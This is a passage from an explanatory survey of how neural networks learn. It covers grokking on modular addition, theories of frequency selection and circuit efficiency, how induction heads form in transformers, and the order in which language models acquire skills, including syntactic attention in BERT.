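| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switched from one way of answering the training examples to another, but the ordinary loss curves did not show this. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both.

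The test loss drops only in the last phase, when the circuit already exists. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that what remains of the memorised solution acts as noise on unseen sums and drowns out the general algorithm. Suppose the circuit adds 8 to the score of the right answer, and the leftover memorisation adds $m$ to the score of one wrong answer. If only these two answers matter, the right one gets probability $1/(1+e^{m-8})$, which is 2% when $m$ is 12, 50% when $m$ is 8, and 98% when $m$ is 4. A steady decline in $m$ would then look like a sudden gain in ability.

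Nobody could have computed these measures during training, because they depend on knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical, because researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

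### Why gradient descent finds cosines

A network can add with cosines, but this doesn't explain why training finds that method. Three later theories try to explain why, all for networks with one hidden layer and no attention.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo $p = 23$, at first on all 529 sums. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each answer. The weights start out random, so each set of 23 is a mixture of waves at 11 frequencies. By the end of training, each neuron's weights formed a nearly pure wave at a single frequency.

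Their explanation is a competition between the frequencies inside each neuron. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the sizes of one frequency in a neuron's input and output weights. Let $D$ be the misalignment between them, defined as twice the phase of the input wave (how far it is shifted along) minus the phase of the output wave. For neurons that square their input, and while all weights are small,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

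At equal sizes, a frequency that is 60 degrees out of alignment grows half as fast as one in perfect alignment, and one more than 90 degrees out shrinks at first. The misalignment $D$ also drifts towards zero, faster when the weights are larger. As in the quadratic networks discussed earlier, a small early lead becomes a very large one. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start out equally large, the one with the smallest initial misalignment wins, with high probability. A neuron therefore ends up with one frequency whatever the random seed, and the seed determines which one.

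A single neuron of this kind gives a poor answer because its output also contains terms that depend on its own phase. In a wide network, the phases are spread evenly around the circle and most of these terms cancel. If the neurons square their inputs, small extra peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$. For 5 + 4 with $p = 7$, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 2.5 (up to a common factor), the answers at the extra peaks, 3 and 1, get 0.75, and the rest get −1. The right answer still has the highest score, by a wide margin once the weights are large enough.

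Kunin and colleagues applied their Alternating Gradient Flows algorithm, which predicts when dormant neurons become active, to a similar network. They encoded each number by shifting an arbitrary pattern of $p$ values by that number. The theory predicts that groups of neurons learn the pattern's component waves one frequency at a time, from the largest wave to the smallest. In a simulation with $p = 20$, they built the pattern from three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order, with a plateau in the loss before each. The theory's lower limit on the wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's size, so halving the size makes this limit eight times longer.

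Both analyses assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the data. It shows that while the weights are small, the gradient depends on the training set only through a few conditional probabilities, called *probability signatures*. The important one is the joint probability of the second number and the answer, given the first number. In modular addition, if the first number is 3, the answer is the second number shifted by 3. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so when the training equations are written in terms of waves, they separate into one independent set for each frequency.

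Weight decay then acts as a threshold. If a frequency is well aligned and has the same size $s$ in both sets of input weights and in the output weights, its equation reduces to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = Cs^2 - \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay and $C$ depends on the data and the type of neuron. The frequency grows only if $s$ starts above $\lambda/C$, and otherwise fades away. In experiments with $p = 113$ and 2,000 neurons, most neurons did shrink towards zero while a few grew, and those few had nearly pure frequencies. Wang and colleagues had also given a tenth of the training examples random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the false answers, and got none of the test sums right. With moderate decay, it learned addition and ignored the false answers. With twice as much decay, it failed to learn.

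The most persuasive part of their paper is a prediction for a different task, the XOR of two numbers from 0 to 63, which compares their binary digits. The same reasoning implies that the features should be patterns of plus and minus ones called the Hadamard basis. This prediction came from the data alone, whereas most explanations of learned features come after someone has seen the features. They then trained a network and found neurons whose weights had these patterns.

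The theories agree that, early in training, frequencies grow almost independently and those with a head start extend their lead. They also agree that the multiplication in step 2 comes from the squared component of a neuron's nonlinearity, because squaring the sum of two waves produces their product. ReLU has such a component. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network with a square or an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with a cube it fell to about 4%. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained with linear or tanh neurons, which like the cube have no squared component, generalised poorly.

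The theories differ on what determines which frequencies the network learns. Kunin and colleagues point to the input encoding, but in the usual encoding for this task (all zeros except for a single 1) every frequency has the same size. Their ordering then favours no frequency, and the result depends on the initial weights, as He and colleagues describe. None of the three theories covers the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, so they don't explain why it used only five of its 56 possible frequencies while the network with $p = 23$ used all 11. Much of the mathematics also assumes training on the complete table of sums. It explains the formation of cosines better than the long delay before they improve test accuracy.

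### Why memorised answers lose out

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), gives the leading explanation of the delay. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the right answers' scores. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two circuits both fit the training data, gradient descent can therefore reduce the total penalty by shifting weight to the more *efficient* one, which produces the same scores with smaller weights.

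"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs three conditions: the network has both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. The paper tests whether these conditions are sufficient by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one generalising and one memorising, and letting training change only their strengths. The simulation grokked when all three conditions held. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally quickly, it fell immediately.

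Efficiency should depend on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example as the training set grows, while a circuit that performs the addition needs no change. So there should be a *critical dataset size* below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on one-layer transformers with $p = 113$.

First they measured the efficiency of each kind of circuit separately. They trained some networks on random answers, so that those networks could only memorise, and others on large datasets, so that they relied almost entirely on trigonometry. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, but the trigonometric ones did not.

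Next they took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a small subset of the sums. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the subset was below a certain size, which they call *ungrokking*. The networks lost the ability to add even though the subset contained no new or conflicting examples. As predicted, the threshold was sharp and didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They found the same pattern on other tasks.

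Finally, they looked for *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs, on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, clearly ended this way, one with a test accuracy of 83%. This is weaker support, since the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. The ungrokking result is much stronger support, because the idea that a network simply needs time to find the right solution doesn't explain why it would later lose that solution.

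The theory doesn't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn. Wang and colleagues offer a partial clue. Early in training, two examples reinforce each other if they share both an input number and an answer. This never happens in a correct addition table, because adding different numbers to 5 always gives different answers. It does happen with random answers, and the loss on examples corrupted this way fell faster at first. But this only helps explain why networks quickly learn random answers, and the memorised answers in grokking are correct.

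The main dispute is over the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, but others, including Power and colleagues, have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it, and it makes their theory harder to refute.

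Researchers have proposed several other explanations. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds a general one. The steady rise in excluded loss is evidence against this. Vimal Thilak and colleagues attributed grokking to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that some optimisers produce, but most of the runs in the efficiency experiments grokked without them. Ziming Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that very large initial weights can cause grokking even on non-mathematical tasks, because the network memorises quickly and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights. Varma and colleagues see this as one way the general circuit can be slow to develop. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues described grokking in 2024 as a late change from lazy training to feature learning. This and the efficiency theory may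 describe the same process in different terms.

The grokking experiment by He and colleagues raises doubt about whether there are two circuits at all. They trained a network on 75% of the sums with $p = 23$. When it had just memorised its training set, at around step 2,200, its neurons were already starting to specialise in single frequencies, with some noise at the others. Test accuracy was about 70%, but only because the network treats 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 alike, and it failed on sums it had seen in neither order. The test loss then dropped as weight decay removed the stray frequencies, although the weights as a whole were still growing. The weights began to shrink only after about step 10,000, when the last errors slowly disappeared. In the transformer, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking while the circuit formed. The memorised solution in the smaller network therefore looks like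 a noisy version of the general one, and the description of two rival circuits fits less well. The two experiments differ in architecture, in $p$ and in the share of sums used for training, so each description could be right for its own network.

### A general algorithm formed by merging states

Networks can also arrive at a general algorithm by routes other than weight decay. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied *streaming parity*, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones of any length and reports whether the number of ones is odd. They used a *recurrent* network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector of hidden activity called its state. The network had 100 hidden neurons and trained on every string of up to ten symbols. It then answered correctly for strings of up to 10,000 symbols, although nothing in its loss rewarded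 it for getting long strings right.

To see how this happened, the researchers converted the network at each epoch into a *finite automaton*, a diagram of states with arrows showing which state follows when the next symbol is 0 or 1. Two strings share a state if they produce the same hidden activity in the network. Parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but the network first built a large tree in which every training string had its own state, which amounts to memorising the training set. Once the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged that every arrow led to an existing state, the network became correct for strings of every length at the same time.

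The states merge because a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden activity. Suppose two strings need the same answer, and the network gets one right and the other wrong. Moving the second string's state towards the first moves its output towards the right answer, so gradient descent pulls the states together, sometimes until they merge completely. Van Rossem and Saxe worked out the conditions for a complete merger. The two strings must need the same output after every continuation in the training data, as 00 and 11 do. The strings must also be long enough, the training data plentiful enough and the initial weights small enough. In their experiments, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and every pair met the first condition.

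Short strings may never merge, so the finished automaton can be correct but have more states than the task needs. The theory covers only pairs of states that are already close together, not the rest of the network. Because it includes neither weight decay nor randomness in training, it is good evidence that gradient descent alone can turn memorised answers into a general rule, at least on a task where many inputs require exactly the same treatment.

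### Grokking in language models

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The transformer that grokked was trained on the same 3,800 or so examples thousands of times. A language model is trained on most of its text about once, so it has much less opportunity to memorise before it generalises. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, training and test loss fell together. Their weight decay setting of 1 was also about ten times what language-model training commonly uses. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on a clear gap between a fast, inefficient circuit and a slow, efficient one. Predicting text involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in speed and efficiency, which would make any transition more gradual.

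The most direct evidence comes from Li, Fan and Zhou's *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, and counted a training example as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. They then matched groups of training examples with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching training examples had levelled off. The delay differed between groups and was longer for examples that the model learned later. They call this *local* grokking because different kinds of data go through it at different times.

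OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues found that after the loss on a group of examples had levelled off, the routes that different examples took through the experts became more alike, and the experts used for each example became more consistent from layer to layer. They interpret this as the model learning shared ways to process examples that it had previously handled separately.

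This shows that a model can keep reorganising itself after its training loss has flattened, but it is weaker evidence of grokking in the original sense. A low loss on text the model has seen at most once need not mean that it memorised anything, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might count it as generalisation. They also sorted benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so a jump at that checkpoint is partly built into the method. Finally, they compared the loss on text with accuracy on questions after extra fine-tuning, whereas the arithmetic experiments used the same task and measure for training and testing.

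There is better evidence that large models form similar circuits than that they form them with similar timing. Kunin and colleagues point to two studies, from 2024 and 2025, that found Fourier features in pretrained language models doing arithmetic. Large models can apparently arrive at the same kind of solution, but we can't tell from these findings whether they memorised the answers first.

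## How attention heads combine into an induction circuit

The networks that learned modular addition did most of their computation in one layer of neurons. Among circuits that span several layers, researchers have most studied the formation of the *induction circuit*, which continues patterns from earlier in the same text. For instance, after a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the circuit makes the network more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. The circuit consists of attention heads in at least two layers, and the heads in one layer are of little use without those in the other.

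### Two heads in sequence

Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter stands for some token. An induction circuit predicts C in two steps:

1. At every position, a *previous-token head* attends to the position just before it and copies the identity of that token into the residual stream.
2. At the current position, an *induction head* in a later layer computes a query from the current token, B. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the position that follows the earlier B. The head attends to that position and copies its token, C, to the output.

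| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Written by the previous-token head | – | A | B | C | A |

The query at position 5 is B, and position 3 is the only place where the previous-token head wrote B. Without that head, the key at position 3 could only contain information about C. The query would then match the first B, and the model would copy B instead of C. This is why ordinary single-layer transformers don't form the circuit.

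The rule works for any tokens, even ones that never occurred together in training, so researchers detect induction heads with random text. They show the model a random sequence twice and compute each head's *prefix-matching score*, which is its average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed that same token in the first copy.

Most later work on the circuit starts from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The paper also reports signs of a different construction in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this construction, an earlier head copies the position of the first B to the second B, and the induction head attends to the position right after the first B.

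### A sudden gain in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to explain *in-context learning*, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. Their *in-context learning score* is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at position 500 and 3.4 at position 50, the score is −0.4, which means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one.

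In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. Its final size was about the same in small and large models. Induction heads formed while the gap was growing, and the loss curve had a small bump then, falling more steeply than before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

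The bump is informative because the loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that most new skills don't visibly change it. The bump also makes it less likely that the jump is an artefact of the chosen score. Olsson and colleagues then looked at single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter novel and found two changes that induction heads would produce. During the window, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

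The heads and the ability appeared together in many models, but something else could have caused both. For example, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They also had data from only about 15 points in training for the large models. The mechanism may also change after the window even if the score stays constant. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that many of the heads that perform induction change later in training.

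To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. With *smeared keys*, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the key at C contains information about B from the start, so one head can do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues point out that this experiment tests how the ability develops, which ablating heads in a trained model cannot do. But smeared keys could help any mechanism that uses the previous token, and they made less difference in larger models.

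Ablations gave the strongest evidence for small models. Small models without MLPs lost almost all their in-context learning when their induction heads were removed. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because attention and MLP layers can interact, and Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also match corresponding words across English, French and German, which makes a broader role for induction heads plausible. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of heads. Both findings could be right, since the in-context learning score covers much more than that one skill.

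More recent evidence comes from changing the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training examples contributed most to the induction heads of small Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters). They then repeated the relevant part of training after removing or duplicating some of these examples, changing at most 10% of the data. Removing the examples delayed or suppressed the heads, duplicating them made the heads form sooner, and doing the same with random examples had no such effect. In-context learning strengthened or weakened along with the heads. This is good causal evidence from models trained on ordinary text, although repetitive examples might also improve in-context learning without involving induction heads.

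### Why a circuit that needs all its parts forms late and fast

A small calculation shows how parts that grow smoothly can produce a sudden ability. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its output is the product $abc$, which should equal 1. If any part is missing, the output is zero. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent changes the first part at the rate

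$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

and the other two in the same way. As in the two-weight chain of a deep linear network, each part barely grows while the others are small, but with a third factor the wait is much longer.

The table gives the time the output takes to reach each of three levels. Parts that have to grow start at a strength of 0.1, and the others start at their final strength of 1.

| Parts that have to grow | 10% of final output | 50% | 90% |
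|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Two | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Three | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about the same time in every row, between 2.0 and 2.2. Adding parts only lengthens the delay before the rise. If the parts start at 0.01, a two-part circuit reaches half its final output at time 4.6 and a three-part circuit at time 99, so the rise looks like a jump on a plot of the whole run. The parts themselves don't jump. When the three-part circuit's output is at 10%, each part already has 46% of its final strength.

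### Clamping parts of the circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Aaditya Singh and colleagues tested whether a real induction circuit behaves like such a product. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could only answer reliably by finding the matching character and copying its label. The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time. Accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

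They divide the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
2. It copies what it finds there into the current position's residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the key for the same character.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

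They then clamped some of these computations to the correct activations, starting at the first step of training, and observed how the network learned the rest. To keep the experiment simple, they left only one head active in the second layer.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| 1 | 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
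| 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| 5 and the values in 3 | 1, 2, 4, and the queries and keys in 3 | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| 1, 2, 5 and the values in 3 | 4, and the queries and keys in 3 | Close to a smooth decline |
| 1, 2, 4, and the queries and keys in 3 | 5 and the values in 3 | Smooth decline |

From these curves they conclude that three subcircuits interact: one for the previous token (computations 1 and 2), one for matching (4, with the queries and keys in 3) and one for copying (5, with the values in 3). Matching and copying each improved smoothly once the network had everything else, like the one-part circuit in the calculation. When the network had to learn two or three of the subcircuits together, it went through a plateau and a drop. The importance of copying was surprising because earlier work had mostly treated it as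 easy and concentrated on matching.

These runs isolate matching and copying, but not the previous-token subcircuit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer et al., 2026) studies that step in a one-layer network that only has to copy the previous token. With the usual softmax attention, the right pattern appeared abruptly once the training set passed about 300 examples. With linear attention, the network first averaged over the whole context and then shifted gradually to the previous token. The paper's theory describes which pattern the data favour at each training set size, not how a single run changes over time, so it doesn't contradict the clamping results. But it suggests that the interaction between parts isn't the only source of abruptness.

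In a related experiment on natural text, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026) trained a 127-million-parameter language model on English and transplanted parts of it into a new, otherwise random model with a new vocabulary. After the new model had trained on 30 million words, transplanting the first layer alone gave 14% of the benefit of transplanting the whole network. Adding four induction heads raised this to 39%, about the same as adding six random heads (37%). Adding two previous-token heads instead raised it to 64%, and adding both kinds gave 79%. The new model could apparently build its own induction heads quickly once it had previous-token heads, as one would expect if supplying one factor of a product shortens the time the others take to form.

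The first layer's MLP adds a constant vector to the residual stream, and the previous-token head relies on this vector to attend purely by position. Fittschen and colleagues also built an induction circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights, and it helped as much as the whole transplanted network. The benefit therefore came from what the circuit does, not from knowledge of English stored in the weights. This benefit shrank once ordinary models had formed their own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words.

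### Many heads for one job

When all eight second-layer heads in the character-matching network were active, each developed some induction behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed the heads one at a time. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point without the strongest head, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, and so could the other seven together. The heads' contributions add up, so removing one head at a time misses most of them. The first layer was also redundant. Its three previous-token heads supplied the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern.

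The network learned the task with only one second-layer induction head active, whichever head that was, but it learned later than with all eight. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network, which resembles the race between neurons that Pinson described. After that, the order in which heads emerged no longer matched how fast they learned alone. The second head to emerge was the third slowest when trained alone. The first head may have helped it form sooner.

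### Which part forms first

Since the induction head depends on the previous-token head, one might expect the previous-token head to form first. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove the opposite for a simplified two-layer transformer that reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and must then recall one label. The symmetry of their task reduces all the weights to 19 adjustable numbers, of which only three become large. These three control attention to the previous token, matching, and copying to the output, and they grow in the reverse of that order:

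- **Copying** comes first, because untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. That average contains the right label, so passing it to the output already lowers the loss a little.
- **Matching** comes next. An untrained first-layer head also averages over everything so far, and an item makes up the largest share of this average at its own label, right after it has appeared. This weak trace is enough for the second layer to start matching.
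- **Attention to the previous token** comes last and grows quickly, because the other two parts now give it a strong gradient.

The first part forms in time proportional to $N$ and the whole circuit in time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof that the parts form in this order assumes that all weights start at zero, that only these three numbers can change, and that the question is always about the last pair. Language models may well follow a different order, because their previous-token heads can also help with other predictions, which could make these heads form earlier.

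### How the data speed up or delay formation

Both heads in the circuit need *sparse attention*, meaning attention concentrated on very few positions. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The emergence of sparse attention* that its emergence is a common cause of sudden improvements. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly over a context of $T$ positions, so the one relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of what the head passes on.

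They analysed a model that reads $T$ vectors of $d$ numbers each and has to output a fixed linear transformation of the last one. Let $w$ measure how much of the transformation the model has learned, and let $\Delta a$ be the amount by which the attention score of the last position exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and near the start

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

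Attention can't improve until $w$ has grown, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the model can use it. After that, attention and $w$ speed up each other's growth. Up to a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, so doubling the context length doubles the plateau. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times in the context, the plateau is about $B$ times shorter.

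Zucchet and colleagues then trained small standard transformers on a recall task that requires an induction circuit. Learning time grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so learning took about 4.8 times as long when the number of pairs doubled and about 1.7 times as long when the vocabulary doubled. The exponent for the number of pairs is close to the 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived. Zucchet and colleagues suspect this exponent is so high because two sparse attention patterns have to form together.

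In the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues found that copying took longer to learn when they increased the number of labels, though matching did not, and that increasing the number of character classes slowed matching but not copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in a language model by making copying harder.

Repetition, by contrast, can make the circuit form faster. Natural text is *bursty*, meaning that a name or phrase tends to occur several times close together. In the recall task, repeating the relevant token within a context made the circuit form up to four times as fast, and using a few tokens more often across the whole training set made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led the networks to other strategies, such as choosing the most frequent value, which fail when nothing repeats.

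For language models, the most useful results come from Aoyama and colleagues, who trained small models on ordinary web text with many different settings. The number of training steps $U$ before induction heads begin to form closely followed

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is now the number of texts in a batch and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the original experiments therefore probably depends on how those models were trained, and other training runs can have a very different one.

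According to this formula, induction heads form in fewer training steps when contexts are longer, but in the recall task longer contexts delay them. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the relevant token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also gives the model more tokens per step and more repeated pairs to learn from. The recall task mostly isolates the first effect.

They also measured how much repetition a model needs to form induction heads. *Frequency* is the share of positions where a token A appears again after an earlier A B, and *reliability* is how often B follows again. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed in models trained on their synthetic text when reliability was 30% or higher, but not when it was 10% or 20%. Rarer repeats have to be more reliable. At a frequency of 1%, the threshold is nearly 90%, according to a curve they fitted to the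 results of 60 models. Reliability matters more than frequency. The heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not at a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although repeated pairs were equally common in both cases.

Ordinary text seems to be well above this threshold. The most influential examples that Chen and colleagues found were very repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code and a string that repeats "Aczg". When they removed such examples, the heads still reached about the same final strength, but later, because the rest of the text contained enough repetition to produce them. Even when they ignored a random 95% of the training examples, the heads began to form.

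## The order in which language models learn, and whether they learn in jumps

The induction circuit forms early in a language model's training, but models learn simple statistics of text first. They learn much of grammar soon after those statistics, and most facts and rarer skills later.

### From word frequencies to composite skills

A model that ignored its context could still lower its loss by giving "the" a higher probability than "cabinet". It could do better by learning which words tend to follow the current one, and a transformer can learn this without attention. It needs a head that attends to the previous position to use the last two words. An *n-gram model* makes such predictions by counting. With $n = 3$, it predicts the next word from how often each word followed the same two words in the training data.

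In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how closely language models' log-probabilities matched those of n-gram models on ordinary sentences from outside the training data. They tested 1,418 checkpoints from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The match with plain word frequencies peaked first, then the match with two-word sequences, and so on for longer ones. As the models moved towards longer sequences, they moved away from shorter ones, and larger models moved further. When all three architectures saw the same data in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. The early part of the learning order therefore seems to come mostly from the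 text.

These are correlations in behaviour. A model could match five-word counts because it has stored them, or because it has learned some grammar that the counts also reflect.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied later skills using 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a word, making it plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks together. For instance, turning "run" into "RUNNING" changes both the word's form and its capitalization. The team tested about 20 checkpoints per model, in four model families, and noted when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. Copying came first, along with simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Changes between capitals and small letters followed, then changes of word form, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step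 arithmetic and other difficult tasks came last. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64.

Models learned composite tasks no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases they learned the composite before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. But composites would also tend to come later if they were just harder, so this is only modest evidence that models build complex skills out of simpler ones.

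The agreement between models depends on counting a task as learned when a model reaches a fixed accuracy. When Liu and colleagues instead used a given fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suspect that this relative measure is misleading, because a weak model can get close to its best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold can inflate the correlations, because the tasks a model never learned all tied for last place, and these may be mostly the same tasks in every model.

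In 2025, Xuyang Ge and colleagues studied the features in Pythia checkpoints with a *crosscoder*, a method related to the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. They found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones begin later. This broadly agrees with the behavioural order, but the finding depends on what their dictionary can express.

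### Syntactic attention and a sharp drop in the loss

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how grammar forms in BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads each specialise in one grammatical relation. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. To measure this structure, they took the best head for each relation and guessed that a word's grammatical parent is the word that head links it to most strongly. The score is the share of correct guesses.

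They trained BERT with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on grammar began to climb only after that. They measured it with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence (for example, "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself").

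To find out whether the grammar scores depend on the attention structure, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head places between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

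| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

By step 300,000, BLiMP accuracy was 62% with the penalty and 75% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so a model without this structure still learns some grammar. Rewarding the structure made the model much worse at its main task and did little to improve its grammar.

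A brief early penalty unexpectedly gave a small benefit, though it was no longer significant by step 300,000. Under the penalty, the loss had an earlier break at about step 6,000, when the model became better at using distant context. Chen and colleagues think this is a competing strategy that the model learns more easily while syntactic attention is suppressed. When they lifted the penalty well before this break, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it long afterwards, syntactic attention never spiked. Lifting it during the break produced the worst models.

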